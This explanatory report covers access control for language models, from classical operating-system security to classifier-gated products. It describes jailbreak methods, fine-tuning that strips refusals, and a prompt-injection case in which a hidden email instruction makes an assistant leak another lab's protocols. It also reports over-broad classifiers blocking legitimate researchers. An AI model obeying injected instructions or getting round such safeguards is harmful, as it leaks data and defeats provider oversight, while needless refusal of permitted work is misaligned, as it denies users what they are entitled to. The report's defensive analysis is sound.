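# Partitioning a Language Model's Capabilities by User Role and Access Level

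## What does it mean to give a user only part of a model?

Partitioning a language model's capabilities means giving each user access to only the capabilities their work requires. The idea comes from computer security, where the principle of least privilege holds that every user and program should have only the permissions its task needs. But a company that offers a language model usually runs the same model for everyone, whether they are a vaccine researcher or someone hoping to build a weapon.

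Interest in giving different users different parts of a model comes largely from dual-use capabilities, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives two standard examples: knowledge of virology can help someone develop a vaccine or a deadly pathogen, and knowledge of cybersecurity can help someone patch a flaw or exploit it. A provider that has to treat all its users alike must either withhold such knowledge from legitimate researchers or make it available to everyone.

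### How a model holds what it knows

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. ("Parameters" is a slightly broader term, but people use the two almost interchangeably.) The first layer receives text as numbers, each later layer transforms the output of the one before it, and the last layer predicts what should come next. This process is called a forward pass. The model writes a reply by making many forward passes, each of which adds a small piece of text.

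*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train a model's weights. In pretraining, they expose the network to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It can make the model better in one field, such as reading radiological images, or change how it responds, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters like. Most models learn to refuse harmful requests during fine-tuning.

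Ordinary training lets what a language model learns about viruses spread through the same weights that hold its knowledge of grammar and cooking. An administrator therefore can't restrict access to virology the way they would restrict access to a document on a file server, where each document is stored separately and can have its own permissions.

The usual way of serving a model does not help either. Most people reach one through an application or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests and get replies. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) observe in *No More, No Less* that a single API endpoint typically serves every user with identical weights. Only the prompt differs between users. In that sense, everything the model knows is within every user's reach. The model may well decline to write down much of it, but the computations that would produce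 the answer are still encoded in the weights, and some prompt may still trigger them.

A developer could train a separate model for each kind of user, leaving different texts out of the training data each time. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call this a gold standard, because a model that never saw a domain has no knowledge of it to leak. But developing one leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and each additional version needs its own training run and upkeep. Most work on partitioning is an attempt to get close to that standard with one model.

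### Capabilities and capability profiles

Roland and colleagues define a capability, informally, as the ability to perform a particular type of task, and a capability profile as a collection of capabilities that one configuration of a model should have. Suppose a provider has three kinds of customer: the general public, a vetted virology laboratory and a vetted security team. It sorts its training material into three domains, numbered 1 for general knowledge, 2 for virology and 3 for cybersecurity. A profile is then a set S of domains to keep, and the provider restricts any domain not in S.

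| User | General knowledge (1) | Virology (2) | Cybersecurity (3) | Profile S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | yes | no | no | {1} |
| Virology laboratory | yes | yes | no | {1, 2} |
| Security team | yes | no | yes | {1, 3} |

Operating-system designers call this kind of table an access matrix. Every profile includes domain 1, since a model without general knowledge is useless. For each S, the provider wants a model with low loss on the domains in S and high loss on the others, where loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text from a domain.

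With N domains, one of them always on, there are 2^(N−1) possible profiles. This example has four, including {1, 2, 3}, which none of the three customers needs. Anthropic's experiment had four restricted domains, so it had 16 configurations. Each added domain doubles the count, so training a separate model for every profile soon becomes impractical.

The formal version replaces capabilities, which are abilities to do something, with domains, which are labeled sets of text. This is convenient because developers can label text. But predicting virology papers well is not quite the same as being able to help in a virology laboratory, and Roland and colleagues concede that loss may not give a complete picture. The notation also assumes that knowledge divides along the same lines as the labels. Some capabilities are entangled, meaning that they rest on the same knowledge or skills, and specifying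 a set S does not separate them.

### Roles, levels and the person asking

The provider still has to decide who gets which profile. *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, by Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn, describes a method in which administrators attach permissions to roles, which are jobs or functions, and then make users members of the appropriate roles. When a virologist leaves the laboratory, the provider only has to end her membership in the role. NIST, the US standards institute, dates the formal model to 1992 and describes it as the predominant model for advanced access control because it reduces the cost of administering security.

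An access level, unlike a role, is a position on an ordered scale of trust, and each level includes everything below it. Military-style systems work roughly this way. An introduction from NIST describes a scheme in which information carries a sensitivity label and people need matching formal authorisation to access it. In terms of profiles, levels are nested sets.

The laboratory and the security team do not fit into a single ordering of access levels, because neither {1, 2} nor {1, 3} contains the other. If the provider could use only levels, it would have to rank one team above the other and give the higher team a domain it doesn't need, which violates the principle of least privilege.

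Within a single domain, though, ordered access levels can be natural. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, sketches a set of levels for pathogen biology. Basic knowledge is open to all, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certification. A working scheme would probably combine roles and levels, using a user's role to decide which domains they can access and their level to decide how much of each domain is available to them.

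Rauba and colleagues control their model with an ordered setting, so any computation available at a low value is also available at every higher one. This works well for access levels, but to serve both the laboratory and the security team, a provider would need more than one such setting, or one that acts on different parts of the model for different users.

To give users different parts of a model, the provider must know who each user is. Authentication establishes a user's identity, while authorisation determines what they may use. Under the NIST definition used by the Digital Government Hub, a person authenticates by proving control of something bound to their account, such as a password or a security key. A member of the security team who logs in correctly is authenticated but still has no authorisation for virology.

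Language models can't reliably authenticate users on their own. In Wybitul's example, a vaccine designer asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, but someone trying to help a virus escape immunity might ask the same question. Any explanation the user adds, such as "I work in a licensed laboratory", is easy to invent. Wybitul therefore wants the evidence to come from outside the conversation, through identity services that charge under $2 per user or through existing professional certificates. He estimates from Anthropic's usage data that about 0.85% of queries would require verification if a crude system demanded it for every query about pathogens. That figure is encouraging for virology, but it would be a mistake to apply it to cybersecurity, where the restricted questions overlap with everyday programming.

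### Four places for the boundary

Once the provider knows that a user isn't allowed to use the model's virology capabilities, it has to enforce that restriction, which it can do in four places.

A provider can restrict access without changing the model by adding software that screens prompts and answers, checking the user's permissions whenever a restricted topic comes up. Such filters are quick to deploy and easy to revise. However, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *SudoLM* that a model that doesn't take authorisation into account may mix public and privileged knowledge in one answer, so the filter refuses users even when public knowledge would have served them. Wybitul adds that screening systems have to be fast and are sometimes less capable than the model they monitor, which makes it easier for attackers to hide things from them. An unauthorised user can still reach any of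 the model's knowledge if the prompt and answer get past the filter.

Developers can build the restriction into the model's learned behaviour. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests from everyone, so a doctor asking about a prescription drug may get the same refusal as anybody else. Liu and colleagues instead fine-tune a model to answer privileged questions only when the prompt contains a secret key, a string of ten random tokens (word fragments). The model cannot verify who entered the key. An unauthorised user can still reach the whole capability by obtaining the key or by finding a wording that defeats the trained refusal.

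A third option is to limit the computation the model can run. Rauba and colleagues keep one set of weights but let each request use only part of their capabilities, by capping the rank of the weight matrices. Rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer can pass on information. An unauthorised user can still use any capability that remains under the cap, which will include some virology if the cap mainly removes other capabilities.

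Finally, a provider can vary which parameters are present in the model each user gets. The simplest way is to train separate models. A cheaper design gives every user a core module and adds separate auxiliary modules for virology and cybersecurity, which the provider switches on or off. Wybitul proposed a variant of this in 2025 as untested theory, and Roland and colleagues have since trained models with switchable modules. An unauthorised user can still access knowledge stored in the remaining parameters, including any virology learned from general biology data.

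Filters and trained refusals are behavioural restrictions, which stop a model from showing a capability it still has. Leaving out parameters is capability removal, because the model serving the user lacks the capability. Narrowed computation is harder to classify. Rauba and colleagues stress that lowering their setting shrinks the set of functions the model can compute, which is a stronger restriction than a refusal. But it leaves the base weights in place, so the provider can reverse it at the next request. Whether it counts as removal for a given user depends on whether the model lost its virology capability along with the unused part, which the mathematics of rank does not establish.

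A hidden capability and an absent one can look the same to a user. In either case, a member of the public who asks about virology gets no useful answer. Telling them apart takes elicitation, an active attempt to bring the capability out.

### Three adversaries

How much the difference matters depends on what an adversary can do to the model.

Most users can only write prompts. They can try to get around a restriction by putting a request in cipher, translating it into a language rare in the training data, or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks of this general kind on leading models. But the provider runs the model, sees the traffic and can close accounts, so all four boundaries offer some protection against these users, and a good filter may be enough for many purposes.

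Other adversaries can fine-tune the model. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists GPT-5 among the models that customers could adapt through an API. Suppose the security team is allowed to fine-tune its model, and one member wants help with virology. If the model has the knowledge but was trained to refuse, a little fine-tuning may undo the refusal. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) cites findings that models can lose their safety training even after benign fine-tuning. If the team's configuration never contained the virology parameters, the member has to teach the model virology and needs the texts to do so.

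That takes more work, but it is not an absolute barrier. Roland and colleagues tested their larger models against an adversary with 512 passages, about half a million tokens. They warn that someone with much more data or computing power should expect to recover part of a domain even from a model that was never trained on it.

An adversary who holds the weights is in a stronger position still. They can leave out the filters, which are separate software, fine-tune for as long as they can pay for it, turn a rank setting back up to its maximum, and switch on any module in the file. The protection that remains depends on which weights they have. If the provider released a copy without the virology module, the holder must rebuild the subject from outside data, though the provider can never recall the copy or monitor its use. If a thief takes the complete set from the provider's servers, every module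 is there and none of the four boundaries holds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

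## Which operating-system access controls carry over to a language model?

Operating-system designers met a similar problem around 1970, when many people began to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that studied this problem for the US Air Force, whose users held different security clearances. The Air Force could clear every user for the most secret information on a machine or run separate computers for separate applications. Both were expensive, and the panel thought better controls might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified systems by 20 to 40 percent. A provider that can't partition a language model's capabilities by user has much the same options today, which are to vet every user or train a separate model for each group.

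Physical security and protected communications could keep most outsiders away from the Air Force's machines. The panel worried more about the "malicious user", who has a legitimate account but tries to access more than it allows. Model providers have to plan for this kind of user too.

To counter this threat, computer scientists developed ways to record what each user may do and ways to enforce that record. The record carries over to language models with few changes. Enforcement carries over to the files and tools around a model, but it mostly fails for the knowledge in the model's weights, because enforcement relies on conditions that ordinary training does not create.

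### Recording who may do what

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described the record of permissions as an access matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or a program acting for one) and a column for each object (anything that needs protection, such as a file or a terminal). Each cell lists what the subject may do with the object, such as "read" or "write". Lampson called the rows "domains", but this report uses that word for labeled sets of text, so it uses Anderson's term "subject" instead.

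For the provider with three customers, the matrix might use two kinds of access. "Ask" lets a subject get answers that draw on a domain, and "tune" lets the subject fine-tune the model on more texts from that domain.

| Subject | General knowledge | Virology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | owner | owner | owner |
| Public | ask | none | none |
| Virology laboratory | ask | ask, tune | none |
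| Security team | ask | none | ask, tune |

A customer's capability profile is the set of columns in which its row contains "ask". The matrix can also record who may change it. Under Lampson's rules, the owner of an object can add permissions for other subjects, and a "copy flag" on a permission lets its holder pass it on. The provider would leave that flag off the laboratory's virology permission so that the laboratory couldn't share it with unvetted people.

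A user who is denied access in one cell of the table may be able to gain it through a permission in another. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, imagine an administrator asking whether a user named O'Hara could ever access a certain file. The administrator must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change the file's permissions, and whether he can change who is able to change them. In the table above, the security team can't ask about virology, but it can fine-tune the model. If nothing limits the texts used for fine-tuning, the team could use that permission to gain access to the model's virology capabilities.

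Most cells in a large access matrix are empty, so systems rarely store the whole table. They can store the filled cells by column, attaching to each object an access control list of the subjects that may use it, or by row, giving each subject a set of permission tokens. Saltzer and Schroeder compare such a token to an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object named on it.

Organisations also avoid filling in the matrix person by person, by using the roles described earlier. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, gave these a formal treatment. One relation links users to roles, and another, called PA, links permissions to roles. A user opens a session and activates some of their roles. The session s then has every permission p that belongs to an active role r:

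permissions(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some role r active in s }

A consultant who works for both the virology laboratory and the security team has the profile {1, 2, 3} when both roles are active. If she activates only the laboratory role to work on vaccines, her profile is {1, 2}, and anyone who hijacks that session can't use it to get cybersecurity help. Sandhu and colleagues present sessions as a way to support least privilege for users with several roles.

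Sandhu and colleagues' model treats permissions as "uninterpreted symbols", because what a permission means depends on the system. This makes roles easy to adopt. A provider can write "ask about virology" into PA today, and the formula will work even if nothing in the language model corresponds to those words. Sandhu and colleagues also expect an administrator to be able to find out what a role permits about as easily as who belongs to it. For a language model, finding the members takes only a database lookup, but finding out what they can get the model to do takes extensive testing.

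Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, explains that a military label combines an ordered level, such as secret or top secret, with a set of unordered categories, such as the projects the information belongs to. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. For example, (top secret, {A}) dominates (secret, {A}), but neither (top secret, {A}) nor (secret, {B}) dominates the other. A provider could use virology and cybersecurity as categories and Wybitul's tiers of pathogen knowledge as levels.

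The number of possible labels grows quickly, but a system may use only a few of them. Four levels and eight categories allow 4 × 2^8 = 1,024 labels, and Sandhu cites an example based on common military practice that used only 21. Providers may also find that most of their possible profiles have no customers, which would at least reduce the number they have to test.

Labels also need rules about reading and copying. Bell and LaPadula (1973) began stating these mathematically in *Secure Computer Systems*, and the Bell-LaPadula model has two main rules for labels. The first is that a subject may read an object only if the subject's label dominates the object's. The second, called the star property, is that a subject may not read secret material while it is writing to a less secret object, because it could copy the secrets across. Bell (1974), in a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, simplified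 the checks by giving each subject a current level. The subject can read at or below that level, write at it, and append to objects at or above it.

### Checking every access

Saltzer and Schroeder picture enforcement as a wall around each protected object, with a door where a guard checks whether the person asking has permission. This picture assumes that the information already falls into separate partitions, and that everything in a partition needs the same protection.

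Memory protection is a simple example of an operating-system access control. While a program runs, a special register in the processor holds the lowest memory address the program may use and the number of locations beyond it that the program may also use. If these numbers are 5,000 and 1,000, the hardware allows a request for address 5,400 and blocks a request for address 7,000. Only the supervisor, the privileged core of the operating system, can change the register. The hardware only compares numbers, so the check works the same way whatever the memory contains.

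Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles, including least privilege and complete mediation. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, even during start-up, recovery and maintenance. If a system stores the result of an earlier check to save time, it has to update that result when the user's rights change.

The principle of fail-safe defaults says that a system should deny access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder reason that a faulty rule in such a system keeps out a legitimate user, who soon complains. If the system instead allowed access unless a rule forbade it, a faulty rule would let the wrong person in, and perhaps nobody would notice.

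Anderson's report proposes a single mechanism to enforce access, the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices. Users must not be able to tamper with it, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

The panel applied these requirements to the Honeywell 635 computer and its GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs needed the supervisor for tasks such as input and output, and the supervisor mostly ran with the memory check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the monitor. Even if the supervisor is treated as the monitor, it was too large to verify, since GCOS III and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Several attempts to break into GCOS III had also succeeded. The report makes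 a similar criticism of all other commercial systems of the time.

The report is also sceptical of break-in tests as evidence of security. Every "tiger team" known to the panel had penetrated the system it attacked. Even if one had failed, the report argues, people would still not have known whether the system was secure.

### The confused deputy

A system can perform every check correctly and still allow the wrong access if a program has more rights than the person using it. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, describes a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given one of its compilers (programs that translate source code into runnable form) the right to write files in a system directory, where it kept statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same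 directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had two sets of rights, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which set to use for a given file. The company could have made the compiler reject the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some users had good reasons to write there. Hardy recalls that every new exception to the rules for opening files created security holes and every new restriction broke legitimate programs. When he last wrote the rules down, they contained fourteen logical operators.

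Hardy's remedy is the permission token. In the Tymshare system, a program supplied a file's name and the operating system separately checked whether the program could write to it. A token both identifies the file and authorises writing to it. The compiler would hold a token for its statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without a token for the billing file could not direct the debugging output there.

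In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved, using a formal model of programming languages, that systems based on access lists and systems based on tokens are fundamentally different, even though they can look like two ways of storing the same matrix.

### Tools and documents outside the model

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to take actions such as searching a folder or sending an email. It can easily become a confused deputy. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a security company, predicts that agents will produce such deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends permission tokens as the solution. The prediction is plausible because agents read text from many sources, and models do not reliably distinguish their user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a web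 page or an email. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

Classical access control works well for folders, database tables and email tools because they are outside the model. Each has a name, and the agent has to request it through ordinary software, which can check the request.

Suppose the virology laboratory uses an assistant that can search a folder of protocols, read a researcher's mailbox and send email. The company that runs the assistant has given it one account with access to every customer's folders. An attacker sends the researcher an email containing a hidden instruction to fetch another laboratory's protocols and forward them to an outside address. When the model follows the instruction, the file server checks the assistant's account, which has access, and returns the protocols. The researcher had no right to them, just as the Tymshare user had no right to the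 billing file.

Under least privilege, the company would give the assistant no standing access at all. When the researcher logs in, the software around the model would create tokens for that session only:

| Tool | What the session's tokens allow |
|---|---|
| Search | This laboratory's protocols folder |
| Mailbox | Reading this researcher's messages |
| Send email | Addresses inside this laboratory |

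Each time the model's output contains a tool request, a separate program reads the tool's name and its arguments, such as the folder or the recipient's address, and looks for a token that covers them. If it finds none, it does not carry out the request. The search of the other laboratory's folder therefore fails, as would the email to the outside address. The program only compares a folder name or an address with a short list, much as memory hardware compares numbers, so it does not have to work out whether an email has misled the model. It can also be small enough to test thoroughly, and nothing the model writes can alter it.

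The checking program must also know whose session it is checking. Lampson describes a system in which the operating system adds the sending process's number to every message, and the sender cannot change it. An agent's checker should likewise learn the user's identity from the login software, never from the conversation. Someone who types "I am the administrator" may then influence what the model writes, but not which tools it can use.

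These restrictions have drawbacks. If the researcher asks the assistant to reply to a collaborator at another university, the email fails until somebody grants a wider permission. If the software asks the researcher to approve every exception, the researcher may start approving them without reading the requests. Saltzer and Schroeder include ease of use among their principles because people have to be able to apply the protection routinely and correctly. Hardy's fourteen operators suggest how complicated the rules can become when designers try to anticipate every legitimate case.

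Tokens also don't stop prompt injection itself. A hidden instruction could still make the assistant send a misleading email to a colleague, because the session allows email to colleagues. Narrower tokens would help. If the researcher has only asked for a summary of the morning's messages, the token can omit permission to send anything. But the software must then identify the task before the agent starts, which is harder than identifying the user's role.

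The same approach works for documents that a model consults. A retrieval system searches a collection and adds relevant passages to the prompt. If it searches only documents that the user may read, restricted passages never reach the model, and no wording of the prompt can extract them. For information that exists only in the restricted documents, this is as effective as capability removal, but it doesn't restrict what the model learned in training. A provider might therefore keep its most sensitive details in controlled documents and out of the training data, although this would protect specific facts better than it would limit general skill in virology.

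An answer based on restricted documents needs protection too. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a system called ADEPT, which gave each new file the highest classification of any data that had gone into it. An assistant could label its answers the same way, so a summary of one public article and one restricted protocol would be restricted. This rule is cautious, since the summary might contain nothing from the protocol.

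Deleting a user's access token for a document blocks later requests, but passages that the assistant has already retrieved may still be in the conversation, and the model processes them again for every reply. Saltzer and Schroeder saw a similar difficulty with files in use. Letting someone finish with a file may expose information that its owner has just realised is sensitive, while cutting them off at once may disrupt their work. To revoke an assistant's access immediately, the provider would have to delete the retrieved passages as well as the token, though this could not take back what the user had already read.

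### What are the objects inside a model?

In Lampson's scheme, the system uses an object's name to locate it. For example, the program that manages files keeps a table of each file's name and disk address. The provider's matrix can have a column named "virology" because Lampson calls the choice of objects a matter of convention. But that name does not point to any particular part of an ordinary model, and using it does not create a boundary in the weights.

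Individual weights are hard to use as objects of access control, because ordinary training does not keep topics in separate weights. The hardware could guard any weight, since each has an address in memory, but the provider would not know which ones to guard. Blocking every weight that a virology text had changed would block nearly the whole model.

This conflicts with the assumption that information falls into separate partitions. It also goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism, which says that users should share as little machinery as possible. A language model that a provider serves whole is almost entirely shared machinery. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that every shared part is a potential path for information between users, and they prefer to put a new function in a library that each user can adopt or replace rather than in the supervisor that everyone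 depends on.

The provider could choose other objects for its columns, such as request topics or the computations a user can reach, which Rauba and colleagues restrict. But only parameter groups that each hold one domain would restore the partitions that the classical designs rely on.

### Why the checks are weaker there

Complete mediation is of little use for an ordinary model's weights, because each forward pass uses practically all of them. Monitoring which weights are used therefore could not distinguish a request for a soup recipe from a request for the structure of a virus. Some models use only part of their weights at a time, but those parts do not necessarily correspond to domains. The provider has to check the prompt and the answer instead.

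Permissions are harder to check for a language model than for an operating system, because a program requests a file by name, but a prompt does not name the knowledge needed to answer it. A person or a program has to decide which domain the question falls under before the provider can look up the user's permission. Even if the access matrix is correct and the lookup never fails, an unauthorized user may still get an answer because a classifier assigned the question to the wrong domain.

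Saltzer and Schroeder mostly discuss direct access, such as a program reading a location in memory. They treat indirect access separately, as when a user asks a database for the average of figures they aren't allowed to see. Their solution is a protected subsystem, a set of programs that alone can read the data and that control what users receive. A model behind an API resembles one, since users can send prompts but can't read the weights. For a salary database, a programmer can write an explicit rule that permits averages and blocks individual salaries, but developers can't yet write such a rule into a language model's weights. They train the model on examples of what to answer and what to refuse, and hope the model generalises correctly.

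Filters and trained refusals also tend to reverse the principle of fail-safe defaults. They are built to detect forbidden requests and let everything else through, so a disguised request that no one anticipated is likely to succeed. A provider could instead answer only requests that clearly fall within a permitted list. This is reasonable for an assistant that books train tickets, but it would make a general-purpose assistant refuse many harmless questions.

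A filter that runs outside the model meets two of the requirements for a reference monitor fairly well. The provider can send every prompt and answer through it, and users who can only write prompts can't edit it. But it does badly on the requirement that people be able to analyse it completely. If 200,000 instructions were too many to verify, a neural-network filter with millions or billions of weights is much harder to verify, because its weights can't even be read as instructions. Attackers can get past such a filter without altering it by finding an input that it misclassifies.

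Trained refusals do worse, because a customer who can fine-tune the model can tamper with them. A model with trained refusals also resembles the GCOS III supervisor, which acted on a user's behalf with the memory check suspended, because the model works on the user's request with all of its knowledge available.

Providers can't assume that people who only write prompts are harmless. Anderson's panel thought that a query system could be secure even on the flawed computers of 1972 if its users could only send queries. A chat window also keeps users away from the server's operating system, but to the model, a prompt is closer to a program than to a query. Users can tell the model to adopt a persona, decode a cipher or work through a task in steps, and each of these instructions changes how the model handles the rest of the text. Providers also can't rely much on a test in which attackers failed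 to get around a refusal, for the reason the panel gave about tiger teams.

A provider can revoke all access to a hosted model at once by closing the account. It can also quickly revoke only the laboratory's access to virology if a filter enforces that boundary, because it can change the filter's list of permissions. If the boundary exists only in the model's learned behaviour, the provider may have to retrain the model. If the laboratory has its own copy of the weights, the provider can't revoke anything.

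### Putting a label on the weights

Sandhu explains that under the military rules for copying information, the system should assume that anything a process has read may end up in what it writes. A new object therefore gets a label that combines the labels of everything the process read to create it. In a personnel database, a report that draws on salary and medical data gets the label {salary, medical}.

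Training is a process that reads texts and writes weights. Suppose general texts have the empty label ∅, virology texts have the label {V} and cybersecurity texts have the label {C}. A model trained on all of them then has the label

L(weights) = ∅ ∪ {V} ∪ {C} = {V, C}

The model uses these weights to produce every answer, so every answer gets the label {V, C}. Neither a member of the public, with clearance ∅, nor the virology laboratory, with clearance {V}, may read any of the answers, including the soup recipe. If the rule is applied strictly, only a user with access to every domain may use the model.

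Providers don't follow this rule, and the classical theory allows exceptions. Sandhu mentions sanitising processes, which take in sensitive information and release a version that is safe for people with less clearance. Bell exempts trusted subjects from the star property, but only if somebody has demonstrated that they will not leak. A provider that offers a whole model to the public is treating the model and its filters as a trusted subject. It can show that the combination resisted a certain number of attacks, which is useful evidence but falls well short of demonstrating that it will not leak.

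Under these labels, the provider could avoid needing the exemption in two ways. The first is data filtering, in which the provider trains one model only on general texts, so its weights have the label ∅ and anyone may use it. The second is to train a core module on general texts, with the label ∅, and a separate module on virology, with the label {V}. The public can then use the core alone, and the laboratory can use both. For this to work, virology texts must never adjust the core, even indirectly, and the labels on the texts must be right. If someone labeled a general biology textbook ∅ even though it had a chapter on viruses, the core could be trained on virology. Even with correct labels, a user could still infer restricted information from permitted answers.

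The rule is stricter than a provider needs in one respect. A single virology abstract among billions of documents would give the whole model the label {V}, although the model would probably learn almost nothing useful from it. The military rules work well for files because a file either contains a secret document or does not. For a model, the provider needs to know how much of a domain it has learned and how much that could help a user, and neither the access matrix nor a security label measures this.

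## How do AI companies give different users different capabilities today?

AI companies have begun to give approved users capabilities that they withhold from everyone else, mainly through filters and trained refusals. The clearest example is a pair of products that Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of organisations can use, are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

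### One model with two names

Anthropic had released an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, but only to cyberdefenders and companies responsible for critical software. Anthropic explained at the June launch that it was concerned about "uplift", meaning help with causing serious harm that an attacker couldn't get from other sources, such as a search engine. It wanted stronger safeguards before it offered the public a model this capable.

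Fable 5's main new safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers for restricted material. When a classifier detects any, the software stops Fable 5 from responding, passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notifies the user of the switch. Anthropic does this because it considers an answer from Opus 4.8 far more useful than a refusal.

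In cybersecurity, the classifiers covered exploiting software flaws and other offensive work. In biology and chemistry, they covered most requests. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Gene therapists need such predictions to design carrier viruses, but someone designing a dangerous virus could also use them.

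A third group of classifiers is designed to detect distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Distillation is a pattern of use that can involve any subject. It matters for partitioning because the copy might lack safeguards, and whoever had it could then use it without the original's access restrictions.

Anthropic lifts these safeguards by domain. Glasswing partners get the model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biomedical researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

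| User | Cybersecurity safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General public | in place | in place |
| Glasswing partners | lifted | in place |
| Approved biology researchers | in place | lifted |

The exemptions are therefore independent of each other rather than cumulative levels of access. They almost exactly match the earlier example of a public user, a security team and a virology laboratory, where the security team and the laboratory each have capabilities the other lacks. Anthropic calls both exempted versions Mythos 5, so one product name covers two capability profiles.

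This differs in one respect from the earlier example, where a profile S either includes a domain or leaves it out. A member of the public who asks Fable 5 about virology still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 provides, so the boundary withholds only the additional help Fable 5 could give. How much protection this gives depends on how dangerous Opus 4.8 is by itself, and Anthropic will have to reassess that danger each time it makes a stronger model the fallback.

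The whole arrangement is also a behavioural restriction. Anthropic reports that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no fallback, and that in those sessions the model performs about as well as Mythos 5. It performs similarly because it is the same model, so the weights that serve the public still contain the cybersecurity and virology capabilities, and a request that gets past the classifiers can reach them.

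### How well the classifiers work

Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations when the classifiers blocked responses outright. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those evaluations, so the result is evidence about how broadly the classifiers catch cybersecurity tasks, but not about how well they resist evasion.

Anthropic investigated the second question by inviting people to look for jailbreaks, techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. Outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), nobody had found a universal jailbreak by June 30. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and aims instead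 to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely. This goal is more modest than the reference monitor's and more realistic for a filter that nobody can verify completely.

Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these blocked but mostly harmless requests a safety margin. A user who finds a minor jailbreak may then unlock only requests within the margin, such as routine defensive work. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

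This margin burdens legitimate users. Suppose the public sends a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier catches 95 of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or 9,999 harmless requests. About 99% of the flagged requests are then harmless, even though the classifier classifies about 99% of all requests correctly. Making it sensitive enough to catch the other five would flag even more harmless requests. Harmful requests should be rarer among vetted professionals, so the statistical case for exempting them is that the same classifier would do little except interrupt their work.

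Complaints began within hours of the launch. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards by using standard cancer terminology. One report is not enough to show how common this was, but it is consistent with Anthropic's description of classifiers that caught most biology requests. Fallbacks occur in under 5% of sessions on average, but they are unevenly spread across users, and an immunologist may see one every day while a novelist may never see one.

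The blogger Zvi defends the trade in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that Anthropic was never going to give the public Mythos 5 without safeguards, so the realistic alternative to using Opus 4.8 for 5% of requests was using it for all of them. This is a persuasive defence of releasing Fable 5 when Anthropic did, but it is weaker for an immunologist, who may have gained very little from the release.

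Anthropic has since narrowed the restrictions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing, mostly by letting through everyday questions on topics such as symptoms and laboratory results. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which flags 60% fewer harmless cybersecurity requests. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, part of this improvement comes from allowing the public to use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. That part reflects a change in what Anthropic permits rather than a more accurate classifier.

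Moving it there also created ordered levels of access within cybersecurity, with discovery open to everyone and exploitation reserved for approved users. The division between public and approved users otherwise remains. TechSpot describes Mythos 5.1 as a version of the same model for approved cybersecurity and life-sciences organisations.

### Limits that users could not see

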